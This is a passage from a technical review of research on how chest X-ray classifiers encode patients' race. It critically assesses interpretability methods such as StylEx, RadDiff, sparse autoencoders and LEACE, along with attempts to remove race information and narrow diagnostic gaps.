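This can reveal a cue that people recognise at once. For a classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye, one attribute was eyeliner thickness. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a sign of sex.

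### The three race attributes

For race, Lang and colleagues report three attributes:

| Change in the X-ray | Prediction that the patient is Black | Explanation the panel considered |
|---|---|---|
| Ribs, shoulder blades and other bones stand out more | Rises | Denser bones |
| The upper lungs are larger | Falls | Chronic lung disease |
| The collarbones are higher relative to the tops of the lungs | Falls | View position |

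The panel did not treat the first attribute as evidence of a biological difference. Nutrition, environment or an unmeasured factor could explain why average bone density differs between the groups. The panel also did not know how much differences in age affected the result.

Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some studies have found this disease less often in Black patients, but others have found that doctors screen them for it less often. The panel knew of no racial difference in lung volume itself and considered the attribute a likely confounder.

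The panel found the effect of the collarbones harder to explain. Collarbones appear higher in front-to-back images, which staff often take at the bedside. Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel expected them to have more of these images. High collarbones should then have made the model more likely to predict that a patient was Black, but they made it less likely. One possible reason is that 68.9% of Black patients' images in the dataset were front-to-back, compared with 75.9% of White patients'.

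This explanation fits the direction of the effect, but view position can account for only a small part of the prediction. If a network recognised the view perfectly, a difference of seven percentage points would give it an AUC of only 0.535. The panel could also have explained the opposite result by pointing to hospitalisation rates. Lang and colleagues present all these explanations as hypotheses for later studies and say that their method cannot establish causes.

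The bone attribute is probably not the main cue, because networks still predicted race well when Gichoya's team capped the brightness of the images. However, that test did not rule out the skeleton as a cue.

### How far StylEx meets the standard

Changing an attribute did shift the race prediction, so StylEx partly meets the first part of the standard. But the shifts may be small for most patients, because an attribute could qualify by moving the prediction by more than 0.15 in only about 10% of the images from each group. The changes were also extreme. If an attribute follows a bell curve, only about one patient in 16,000 lies four standard deviations or more from the average.

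The generator may also have changed more than the visible feature. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that such methods explain one black box with another, so a quirk of the generator can look like a cue the classifier uses. With StylEx, changing the number that makes the ribs stand out might also add a faint pattern elsewhere. The classifier could be responding to that pattern, while the panel sees only the ribs. One way to check would be to outline the ribs in real X-rays, brighten them with ordinary image software, and run the classifier again.

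Kelly and colleagues propose a method that needs no generator. It compares a healthy patient's image with a similar image of an ill patient, and finds a small set of pixels in the ill patient's image that is enough for the classifier to make the diagnosis. It then shifts a patch of the healthy patient's image towards those pixel values until the classifier's answer changes. They tested the method on brain scans and skin photographs. It may work less well for race, because networks can still predict race from a chest X-ray when any one of nine squares of the image is missing.

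How the team chose attributes for discussion matters even more for race. The panel did not have time to discuss them all, so one expert selected some in advance, partly by whether the change was easy to see. Lang and colleagues add that experts could see some changes in the animations but could not clearly describe or explain them. The published attributes are therefore the ones that people found easiest to understand, and the classifier may depend more on others.

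StylEx has not met the second part of the standard. The panel knew which way each attribute moved the prediction, and nobody asked readers to use the panel's findings to identify patients' race in new X-rays.

### Describing the difference in words

*RadDiff*, published by a Stanford team in January 2026, tried to describe the cue directly in words. Its tool compares two sets of X-rays and lists findings that are more common in the first. It has two main parts, a proposer and a ranker.

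The proposer takes 20 random X-rays from each set. One program writes a short report on each X-ray, and a language model reads the reports, looks at the images and suggests differences, such as "hyperinflated lungs". Since 20 images may not be typical, the ranker checks each suggestion against the full sets. It uses a model trained on X-rays and their reports to measure how well the phrase matches each image, and calculates

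score = average match in set A − average match in set B.

A phrase's score is the difference between its average match in the two sets, so a phrase with 0.30 in one and 0.26 in the other scores 0.04. The best phrases go back to the proposer for another round, along with enlarged views of the relevant parts of the images.

To study race, the team trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, split equally among White, Asian and Black patients. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The team then selected White and Asian patients' X-rays for which the classifier was more than 95% confident, and ran the tool on these two sets.

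For White patients, the tool listed large hiatal hernias (part of the stomach pushing up through the diaphragm), overexpanded lungs, implanted ports for giving drugs, and breathing tubes that ended about 3.5 cm above the fork of the windpipe. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten descriptions were normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs. A comparison of White and Black patients also linked White patients to more tubes, hernias and fluid around the lungs.

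The paper concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction, which is a strong claim given how the tool performed in testing. The team tested it on 57 pairs of image sets whose true difference radiologists had confirmed. Its top description scored 47%, with half marks for a partial match. On the 13 pairs that radiologists had rated hard, it scored 23%, equivalent to three correct answers. An earlier general-purpose tool scored 2% overall. Every test pair had a difference that a radiologist could name, but radiologists know of no such difference for race.

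Another problem is that the tool would tend to list devices and diseases whatever cue the classifier was using. The programs that write the reports and match phrases to images learned from radiology material, and radiologists write about tubes, hernias and fluid, not slight differences in contrast or texture.

Most importantly, a difference between two sets of images need not be what the classifier relies on, because the classifier selects the images but plays no part in the scoring. Suppose a classifier responds only to contrast, and older patients have both higher-contrast images and more hernias. The images it selects with high confidence will then contain more hernias, and the tool will report them, even though removing a hernia from an X-ray would not change the classifier's answer. The study did not change any of the cues to test whether the classifier relied on them. Gichoya's team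 had also found that networks predict race well from X-rays with no finding, so hernias and fluid around the lungs cannot be the main cue.

The paper also describes the normal findings in Asian patients as underdiagnosis, but these patients may have been healthier. The classifier predicted race, not disease, and the comparison was made without checking how many of the patients were actually ill.

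This approach has not yet met either part of the standard, but it produces specific suggestions that other researchers can test by editing the images.

### Editing real X-rays

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this kind of test, though for diseases rather than race. The user supplies a real chest X-ray and a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass", and the software adds that finding to the image. A radiologist and a trainee reviewed 800 edited X-rays and judged 93% of them realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so these figures may be too favourable.

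The team then added one disease at a time to X-rays with no findings and ran four existing diagnostic models on them. The models' predictions for other diseases also rose. In one model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues concluded that the models probably use one disease as a shortcut for another.

The first part of the standard calls for this kind of experiment, but it works only if the edit changes nothing else. With RoentMod, an enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of images when the team had requested something unrelated, so a model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images was right. Cooke and colleagues also warn that edited images may contain subtle changes that readers cannot see.

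Min, You and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, found that such changes can affect race prediction. They used several programs to edit diseases into or out of chest X-rays, then ran a race classifier on the results:

| Images | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.996 |
| Edited with RadEdit | 0.80 |
| Edited with BiomedJourney | 0.79 |
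| Edited with the team's own program, without limits on the region | 0.96 |
| Edited with the team's own program, only in regions relevant to the disease | 0.98 |

Most of the improvement came from the team's program, and restricting the edits to certain regions added only a little. Nobody had set the older editing programs to change anything about race. They may have altered the cues that the classifier uses or left traces that confuse it, and we cannot tell which from the AUC. Anyone who uses an editing program to test a proposed race cue should therefore first measure how much an unrelated edit by the same program changes the prediction.

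Min and colleagues used only back-to-front images, so the classifier's AUC of 0.996 on real X-rays cannot depend on view position. That AUC could be too high if the classifier's training data included some of these patients.

### Concept vectors

Another way to test a proposed cue is to change the network's features instead of the image. The researcher collects images with and without some concept, such as an enlarged heart, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart by their features. The direction that best separates the groups is called the concept vector. Moving a patient's features in this direction should affect the network in the same way as enlarging the heart in the image.

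To calculate the effect on the score, we can multiply the change in each feature by that feature's weight in the prediction layer and add up the results. If we applied this to a race classifier, a total near zero would mean the concept has little direct effect on its answer.

Maksudov and colleagues used concept vectors to alter chest X-rays. They added a vector to an X-ray's features, or subtracted it, and had a second network turn the result back into an image. They then compared the area that changed with the area doctors had marked, dividing the shared area by the combined area, so a perfect match scores 1. For an enlarged heart, the best vector scored 0.36, better than the 0.29 of an earlier method. For small nodules, it scored less than 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the earlier method. The team thinks the second network does not reproduce fine detail well enough.

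They tested only diseases. For race, the main difficulty is that someone has to name the concept first. A researcher could build a vector for "bones that stand out" to test the suggestion from StylEx, but could not use this method to discover a cue that nobody has thought of. A vector for race itself would not help much, because it would be a linear probe that combines every difference between the groups, including age and illness.

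A vector can also represent more than the concept it is named after. If most of the example images with prominent bones come from men, the vector will partly represent sex.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts in advance. They try to split a network's features into parts that people can name afterwards. A single feature often responds to several unrelated things, while a single concept is often spread over many features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the features as a combination of a few units chosen from a much larger set:

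- u = the k largest values of E·z, with all others set to zero
- z′ = D·u

Here z is the list of features, u the list of units, and z′ the reconstructed features. E and D are tables of weights that training adjusts to make z′ as close as possible to z. Since only k units can be active at once, each unit tends to specialise in something that recurs across images. Researchers then name each unit by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

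Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied this method to 909,873 CT and MRI images. For one foundation model, they rewrote 1,024 features as 8,192 units, of which about 40 were active per image. A language model that can read images wrote descriptions of the 100 most consistent units. A second copy of the language model was given each unit's images and five descriptions, and picked the right description for 83 of the 100 units.

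The paper also reports that ten units recovered 87.8% of another foundation model's performance at recognising anatomy. This percentage is a ratio of AUCs, which fell from 0.91 to about 0.80. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the ten units kept roughly 73% of the model's improvement over guessing.

Several teams have used sparse autoencoders on chest X-rays. Wesp and colleagues describe a 2024 study that used a small number of the autoencoder's units to help write radiology reports. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) found that units were easier to interpret than the original features of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used units to automatically identify spurious cues in CheXpert.

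None of these teams appears to have tested whether any unit represents race. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) examines race, but in language models, which work with text. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, no one had identified the internal mechanism behind any spurious correlation in a medical vision transformer, a common type of imaging network.

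The closest evidence concerns age. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. In one model, 7 of the 20 units that best predicted glaucoma were also among the 20 that best predicted whether a patient was 60 or older, compared with less than one expected by chance. An eye doctor who did not know the labels judged 13 of 19 units clinically meaningful. One of the rejected units predicted short-sightedness well but responded to the border of the image.

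A unit that predicts race could be mixed in the same way, so its name might describe only part of what it does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that changing a unit may not have the expected effect, because a unit can do different things in different contexts.

Race may also be hard for sparse autoencoders to capture. In the earlier example, 1,000 cues that each differed between the two groups by 0.1 standard deviations gave an AUC of 0.99. If the groups are equally large, this difference accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in each cue. The most accurate autoencoder that Wesp and colleagues trained left out about 6% of the variation in the features. An autoencoder could therefore lose the whole race signal and still appear to reconstruct the features well.

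Researchers could check this by training one probe for race on the original features and another on the autoencoder's units. Askari and Golnari got an AUC of 0.78 for race from RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model. If a probe on the units scored much lower, the autoencoder would have lost part of the signal, and there would be little point in searching the units for it.

### Testing whether people can learn a cue

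None of these methods has met the second part of the standard, although a simple experiment could test it. Two groups of radiologists could practise identifying patients' race from the same X-rays, seeing the recorded race after each answer. One group would also learn the proposed cue, for example that the bones stand out more in Black patients' images. Both groups would then judge new X-rays. If the group that learned the cue did better, the explanation would have helped beyond practice alone.

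The number of X-rays needed depends on how much the cue helps. Suppose the new X-rays come from equal numbers of Black and White patients, so that guessing is right 50% of the time. Showing that a reader does better than guessing would take about 200 X-rays if the cue makes the reader right 60% of the time, and about 780 if the figure is 55%. Comparing the two groups of readers would take more. A cue as weak as those in the example makes a person right only 52% of the time. Showing that would take about 5,000 X-rays, and a radiologist would gain almost nothing from learning the cue.

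## Attempts to remove the race information, 2022 to 2026

Radiologists know of no cue they could learn to look for, so several teams have tried to remove the race information. They have distorted and cropped images, changed how they train networks, and edited the features of trained models. Most of these methods make race harder to predict, but no team has shown that removing race information reliably narrows the racial gap in missed diagnoses.

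One common proposal for making AI fairer is to delete the features that encode race, so that a model becomes "colorblind". In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues thought this could be impossible in medical imaging, because networks still predicted race from badly degraded images. They recommended that developers check a model's results for racial gaps instead.

Their experiments are weak evidence about disease models, though. The networks were trained specifically to predict race, whereas ordinary disease models encode much less information about it, so later methods had less to remove. The team also degraded whole images without using race labels, which later methods used to work out what to remove.

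### Whether removal would help patients

Gichoya and colleagues also mention critics who consider removal ineffective or even harmful. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) explained how removal could do harm in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*. If a model's features contained no information about race, they would have the same distribution in every racial group. The prediction layer calculates diagnoses from the features alone, so the model would label the same share of each group as ill and make mistakes whenever a disease is more common in one group.

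In the MIMIC-CXR sample of Glocker and colleagues, 27.3% of White patients' X-rays and 16.4% of Black patients' X-rays show an effusion. A model that flags 16.4% of each group's X-rays as showing an effusion misses at least 40% of White patients' effusions. One that flags 27.3% of each group's X-rays wrongly flags at least 13% of the effusion-free X-rays of Black patients. Petersen and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that, whatever shared rate a model uses, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, here 10.9 percentage points.

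A milder goal is to hide race only among patients with the same diagnosis. The model can then label a larger share of one group than the other as ill, and its error rates are the same for both. But it is no longer calibrated for each group, meaning that the same score corresponds to a different risk in each. If 20% of patients with an effusion and 5% of patients without one get a score in a certain range, whatever their race, then with the prevalences above, 60% of the White patients in that range have an effusion, but only 44% of the Black patients do.

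Either kind of removal can also hide real differences in disease severity between groups. If the ill patients in one group have more advanced disease on average, the network can match their features to the other group's only by representing a severe case in one group like a moderate case in the other. To do this, it has to respond to race in its early layers, so removing race from the features can require the model to treat similar patients differently because of their race.

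Petersen and colleagues think people really want a model whose answer would stay the same if only the patient's race were different. Nobody has a good definition of this for an X-ray. The team uses sex as an example. A "male version" of a woman's X-ray might need a different torso, different organ sizes and a different presentation of the disease, and it is unclear which of these a diagnostic model should ignore. For race, researchers do not even know what they would have to change.

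The paper also describes a possible benefit of encoding. A network could learn a continuous scale for whatever physical differences matter to a diagnosis, instead of sorting people into racial categories, and this might suit patients of mixed race better. Petersen and colleagues call this highly idealised.

These arguments are strongest against removing every trace of race. Petersen and colleagues accept that stopping a model from encoding race more strongly than its task requires may help. The prevalence figures in a hospital's records may also be wrong if doctors overlook a disease more often in one group.

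### Distorting the images

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried to hide race by distorting X-rays so heavily that a network could not rely on the exact shape or position of anything in them. They used 194,359 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and changed them at random in four ways:

- They rotated the image by up to 90 degrees in either direction.
- They applied a shear, which slants the image, of up to 45 degrees in either direction.
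- They shrank the image to between 40% and 100% of its size.
- They added a fisheye distortion with a strength of 0.4 around a random point.

To find out how much this hides, the team trained one network to predict patient characteristics from ordinary X-rays and another to predict them from distorted ones:

| Characteristic | AUC on ordinary X-rays | AUC on distorted X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Race: Asian | 0.937 | 0.712 |
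| Race: Black | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| Race: White | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |

The distortions removed a good deal of the race information and only slightly reduced the average AUC for detecting diseases and other findings, from 0.744 to 0.724. But the AUC for predicting race was still 0.826, far better than guessing, so much of the race information survived even when the image was turned on its side and made to bulge in the middle.

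Histogram equalisation probably does not explain why Jabbour and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.66 in their 2020 study, which used it. Wang and colleagues also applied it to every image, and their network still reached an AUC of 0.954 for Black patients on ordinary X-rays.

Wang and colleagues report that a disease model trained on distorted images had a 5.45% smaller racial disparity in its error rate. In absolute terms, the disparity fell by about a third of a percentage point, from 0.055 to 0.052. The confidence intervals (0.010 to 0.100 and 0.007 to 0.097) overlap almost entirely, so the distortions may have had no effect on the disparity. The racial disparity in calibration error rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.018.

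The results also cast doubt on the proposed explanation that the gaps narrowed because the model could no longer recognise the group. The distortions hid race much better than sex, so the larger improvement should have been for race. Instead, the disparity in error rate fell by 22% between the sexes and by only 5% between racial groups. The disparity between the sexes was small to begin with (0.027), so the difference between these reductions may be due to chance.

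The method requires no race labels, and a hospital can use it on a finished model without retraining. Wang and colleagues made 12 distorted copies of each test image and averaged the model's predictions. This lowered the racial disparity in error rate to 0.047, but raised the disparity in precision (the share of positive results that are correct) from 0.044 to 0.060.

### Masking, cropping and contrast

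In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (March 2026), Dishantkumar Sutariya and Eike Petersen tried three gentler changes. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image to a rectangle that contains the lungs, so parts of the ribs, heart and spine remain. CLAHE evens out the contrast separately in small tiles of the image.

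They trained disease models on MIMIC-CXR, five for each method, and used probes to measure how much race information the features contained. They then repeated the tests on 51,627 X-rays from CheXpert:

| Method | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
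| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

At the outside hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected the diagnoses. Masking lowered it further but made the diagnoses much worse. Contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalization (CLAHE) did not change how well the model predicted race. At the hospital that supplied the training data, none of the methods had much effect on race prediction.

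Cropping seemed to remove race information from the Stanford images but not from the Boston ones, which is odd. The probe is a likely reason. Sutariya and Petersen used CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, only for testing, so they must have trained the probe on Boston patients. The lower score at Stanford could mean that the features of cropped images contain less race information there, or only that the pattern the probe learned in Boston works less well on them. Training a new probe on CheXpert would show which explanation is right.

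Hiding race more effectively also did not reliably narrow the gaps in diagnostic performance between racial groups. On CheXpert, the average difference in AUC between the groups was 0.078 with unaltered images, 0.079 with masking (which hid race best), 0.071 with CLAHE (which did not hide it), and 0.068 with cropping. The paper gives no margin of error for these differences.

The unmodified model was already strong. Sutariya and Petersen had left out side views, used one image per patient and applied mild rotations, all of which earlier studies had recommended for reducing bias. They suggest that preprocessing might have a different effect on a more basic model.

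### Training a network to hide race

Instead of changing the images, developers can change what training rewards. In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to predict race from the features while the main network learns to diagnose disease. The training program adjusts this second classifier to predict race as well as possible, and adjusts the backbone to make it fail. The backbone's weights change so as to reduce

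loss = error in diagnosis − λ × error in predicting race,

where λ sets how much hiding race matters compared with diagnosing correctly. With λ = 0.5, a diagnostic error of 0.40 and a race error of 0.30 give a loss of 0.25. If some change to the backbone raises the diagnostic error to 0.42 and the race error to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.12, and training keeps the change. The network has given up a little accuracy to hide race.

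The method requires race labels for the training patients, and λ is hard to choose. It also does not guarantee that the race information is removed, because a new classifier trained afterwards on the frozen features may predict race even if the original classifier failed to do so during training.

Group reweighting changes how much each patient counts in training, but does not try to hide any information. ReSample shows the network images from small groups more often, and GroupDRO gives extra weight to the group on which the network currently does worst.

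Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared these methods by training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four patient characteristics, six training methods, 12 technical settings and three random starting points. The tasks were "no finding", effusion, enlarged heart and collapsed lung. The characteristics were age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. Two of the six methods, DANN and CDANN, were forms of adversarial training. DANN hides the group among all patients, while CDANN hides it among patients with the same diagnosis.

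### The link between encoding and fairness gaps

Yang and colleagues first tested whether models that encode race more strongly, as measured by a probe, also have larger gaps between Black and White patients in the rate of missed disease. For effusion, the correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For "no finding", it was 0.81 when they compared White men with Black women and 0.82 when they compared age groups.

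A correlation of 0.71 means that differences in encoding account for about half the variation in the gap. The study included thousands of models, but the reported p-value implies that this correlation comes from only about 30 of them. These models differed in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. A setting that makes a model learn less overall could weaken its encoding of race and also change its gap, without the weaker encoding causing the change in the gap.

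Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode race without using it, but conclude that the models do use demographic shortcuts. The correlation is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it. When the team balanced the test patients for age, race and disease, the racial gap for "no finding" shrank, as it had in Glocker's study, but significant gaps remained for other combinations.

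### Corrections that stop working at another hospital

The corrections worked well on new patients from the same hospital. The rates at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. DANN and GroupDRO could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. GroupDRO does not try to hide the patient's group, so a gap can evidently be closed without removing that information. Lotter's calibration by X-ray view, described earlier, also narrows a gap without hiding race.

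The improvement came with drawbacks, as Petersen and colleagues had predicted. Among the models for "no finding", those with smaller racial gaps in missed disease tended to have larger racial gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.64. They also did worse on two measures of how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms. Yang and colleagues mention another danger, levelling down, in which a method equalises the groups by making the model worse for the group it served best.

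The team then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and characteristic, the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was weak. For effusion and age, however, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98.

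Moving a model to a new hospital can create a gap between groups because the move affects one group more than another. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a "no finding" model trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in women and men there. In Boston, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

A correction can even backfire elsewhere if it compensates for something specific to one hospital. For example, if contrast settings at a Boston hospital made a model's scores too low for Black patients, training might cancel this out by raising their scores. At a hospital with different settings, the same increase would make their scores too high.

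Developers usually have no data from the hospitals that will buy their model, so Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing a model in advance. Picking the model that encoded the patient's group least led to smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the training methods, DANN had the smallest gaps elsewhere on average. These results are the best available evidence in favour of removing the race information.

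It is uncertain how far this average applies to race. By my count, only 8 of the 42 combinations of collection, characteristic and task involve race, because CheXpert is the only outside collection that records it. The other 34 concern only age or sex. The p-values in the comparison also exaggerate the certainty. One is smaller than 10⁻⁹⁰, which is impossible when comparing 42 results with 42 others. It seems to come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same results as separate evidence.

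### Erasing race from the features

A developer who receives only a foundation model's features cannot retrain the model. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to edit the features directly. The method is a form of concept erasure, which changes features mathematically so that a given class of classifiers cannot use them to predict an attribute. *LEACE* does this for linear classifiers, which calculate a weighted sum of the features.

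The simplest version of LEACE uses the race label of every patient. For two groups, its formula comes down to

z′ = z − (B − W)(r − p),

where z is the patient's features, B and W are the average features of Black and White patients, r is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White patient, and p is the share of Black patients. If a feature averages 3 in Black patients and 2 in White patients, and 20% of patients are Black, the formula subtracts 0.8 from each Black patient's value and adds 0.2 to each White patient's. Both groups then average 2.2.

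A hospital would not normally enter a patient's race to get a diagnosis, so the standard version needs labels only once, to calculate an edit that then applies to everyone:

z′ = z − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (z − μ).

Here μ is the average of the features over all patients, and Σ is a table of how the features vary together. The calculation has three steps:

1. It subtracts the average and rescales the features (Σ^−½), so that they all vary equally and none is correlated with another.
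2. It picks out the part of the result that lies in the direction in which the groups' averages differ (P).
3. It reverses the rescaling (Σ^½) and subtracts this part from the original features.

In the earlier example with two features, the disease score was their sum and race showed up in their difference. If the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, LEACE removes the difference. The patients with features (3, 1) and (1, 3) both end up with (2, 2), so nobody can tell their races apart from the features, and both still have a disease score of 4.

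After LEACE edits the features, every feature has the same average in each group, and no linear classifier can predict race better than one that gives every patient the same answer. LEACE makes the smallest average change to the features that achieves this. But the guarantee holds only for the patients whose data went into the calculation, and only for linear classifiers. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one group, and is −1 for half of the other group and 1 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so LEACE does not change the feature, but a classifier that squares it can identify every patient's group.

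### What erasure did to the gaps

In November 2026, Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase race, sex and age together from the features of chest X-ray models. They worked with 15,000 CheXpert patients and trained small nonlinear networks on the features to make diagnoses. BiomedCLIP is a foundation model trained on biomedical images and text:

| | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
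|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for race, linear probe | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.802 | 0.541 |
| AUC for race, nonlinear probe | 0.683 | 0.591 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 and largest age group | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black and White patients | 9.5 points | 4.4 points | 10.6 points | 9.6 points |

LEACE removed almost all the race information that linear probes could detect, but nonlinear probes could still detect some. For sex, it barely affected nonlinear probes, whose AUC on RAD-DINO's features fell from 0.998 to 0.994. The diagnostic networks were also nonlinear, so they could still have used the remaining information.

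Erasure most clearly helped young patients. On BiomedCLIP, the age gap fell by about two thirds, and it fell in all three repetitions. Diagnostic AUC dropped by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and about 0.01 on RAD-DINO. But patients aged 80 and over, who had been slightly less likely than the largest age group to have their disease missed, became slightly more likely.

The result for race is inconclusive. The gap between Black and White patients halved on BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval included zero, and on RAD-DINO the gap hardly changed. With only three repetitions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

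Askari and Golnari erased race and age at the same time, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to removing race. Black patients in CheXpert are younger on average, and the models missed disease most often in young patients, so erasing age alone might have narrowed the racial gap. Erasing each separately would show which mattered.

The researchers also included the test patients when they calculated the edit. They intended the edit as an experiment, not a method for hospitals, which would have to apply it to new patients.

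### Why erasure can conflict with a correct diagnosis

Also in November 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that two forms of linear erasure conflict whenever the attribute and the diagnosis are associated. Global erasure, which LEACE performs, gives the groups the same average features over all patients. Within-diagnosis erasure makes those averages equal among patients who have the disease, and again among patients who do not. With such an association, no features can satisfy both and still let a linear classifier detect the disease from a difference in average scores.

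A model whose average score is 1 for patients with an effusion and 0 for patients without one, regardless of race, satisfies the within-diagnosis condition. But its average score is 0.273 over all White patients and 0.164 over all Black patients, a difference of 0.109, because effusions are more common in the White patients. Global erasure requires the two averages to be equal. A model that still detects effusions can meet this requirement only by scoring Black and White patients with the same diagnosis differently.

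If erasure leaves the distance between ill and healthy patients the same in both groups, it has to raise every Black patient's score by 0.109 relative to White patients with the same diagnosis. In the next table, I assume that scores follow bell curves, that the AUC within each group is 0.90, and that the threshold lies halfway between ill and healthy White patients:

| After global erasure | White patients | Black patients |
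|---|---|---|
| Effusions that the model misses | 18.2% | 13.5% |
| False alarms among patients without an effusion | 18.2% | 23.9% |

The model in this example treated both groups alike before the erasure but not afterwards. The overall AUC falls only from 0.900 to 0.897, so someone checking only that figure would miss the change, as in the earlier example about the results of Kim and colleagues.

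Real models already miss more effusions in Black patients, so a shift in this direction could narrow that gap. But the size of the shift depends on how common the disease is in each group at the hospital that supplied the data, not on how much the model relied on race. The shift would therefore match the gap only by coincidence, and might not match it at another hospital.

He and colleagues tested their theory on chest tubes rather than race. They used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, and imagined that it wanted to share their features for detecting collapsed lungs without revealing which patients had a tube. The association is very strong. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without. The team compared LEACE with their own variant, which erases the attribute within each diagnosis, on features from RAD-DINO:

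| AUC | Original features | LEACE | Within-diagnosis erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear diagnosis much less accurate, and a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The new variant hid the tube about equally well and kept most of the diagnostic accuracy. For race the loss of accuracy should be far smaller, because the difference in prevalence is 11 percentage points for effusion and 77 for the chest tube. In tests on photographs of faces, He and colleagues found that their variant had an advantage only when attributes were strongly associated.

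They also tested an older method that, like the simplest version of LEACE, uses each patient's label to subtract the average difference between the groups. It made chest tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising a nonlinear classifier's AUC by 0.07 to 0.14 over the original features. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so the subtraction also removes part of the typical appearance of a collapsed lung from every patient with a tube. This creates a new difference between patients with and without a tube who share a diagnosis, which a classifier can use to detect the tube.

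### How much a correct diagnosis reveals about race

He and colleagues also give a formula for how well someone could guess the attribute from a correct diagnosis alone:

AUC = 0.5 + (difference in prevalence) / 2.

For effusion in MIMIC-CXR, this is 0.5 + 0.109 / 2 = 0.554. The same figure comes from taking random pairs of X-rays, one from a White patient and one from a Black patient, and guessing that the X-ray with an effusion is the White patient's. The guess is right in the 22.8% of pairs where only the White patient has an effusion, and wrong in the 11.9% where only the Black patient has one. In the remaining 65.3%, both patients or neither have an effusion, so the guess is a coin toss. The total share of correct guesses is 22.8% plus half of 65.3%, or 55.4%.

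A model that diagnoses effusion perfectly therefore reveals race with an AUC of 0.554, even if it has learned nothing else about the patient. To reach 0.5, the level of chance, it would have to make some wrong diagnoses. The AUC rises when a model reports several diseases, because each diagnosis adds a little information about race. Using all the labelled diagnoses together, Gichoya and colleagues predicted race with an AUC of up to 0.57 in CheXpert.

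Glocker's probes predicted race from the features of ordinary disease models with an AUC of about 0.78 on CheXpert. Correct diagnoses alone would produce an AUC of around 0.57, so most of the race information in those features is not a by-product of them. Petersen and colleagues' argument about prevalence rules out lowering the AUC to 0.5, but it does not rule out lowering it to around 0.57.

Reaching that level would not prove that only the diagnosis remains. In the chest-tube experiment, the formula gives a limit of 0.886. After LEACE, a classifier without access to the diagnosis detected the tube with an AUC of 0.804, which is below that limit. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier still reached 0.771, when it would have done no better than chance if only the diagnosis remained. A probe for leftover race information should therefore compare Black and White patients who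 have the same diagnosis.

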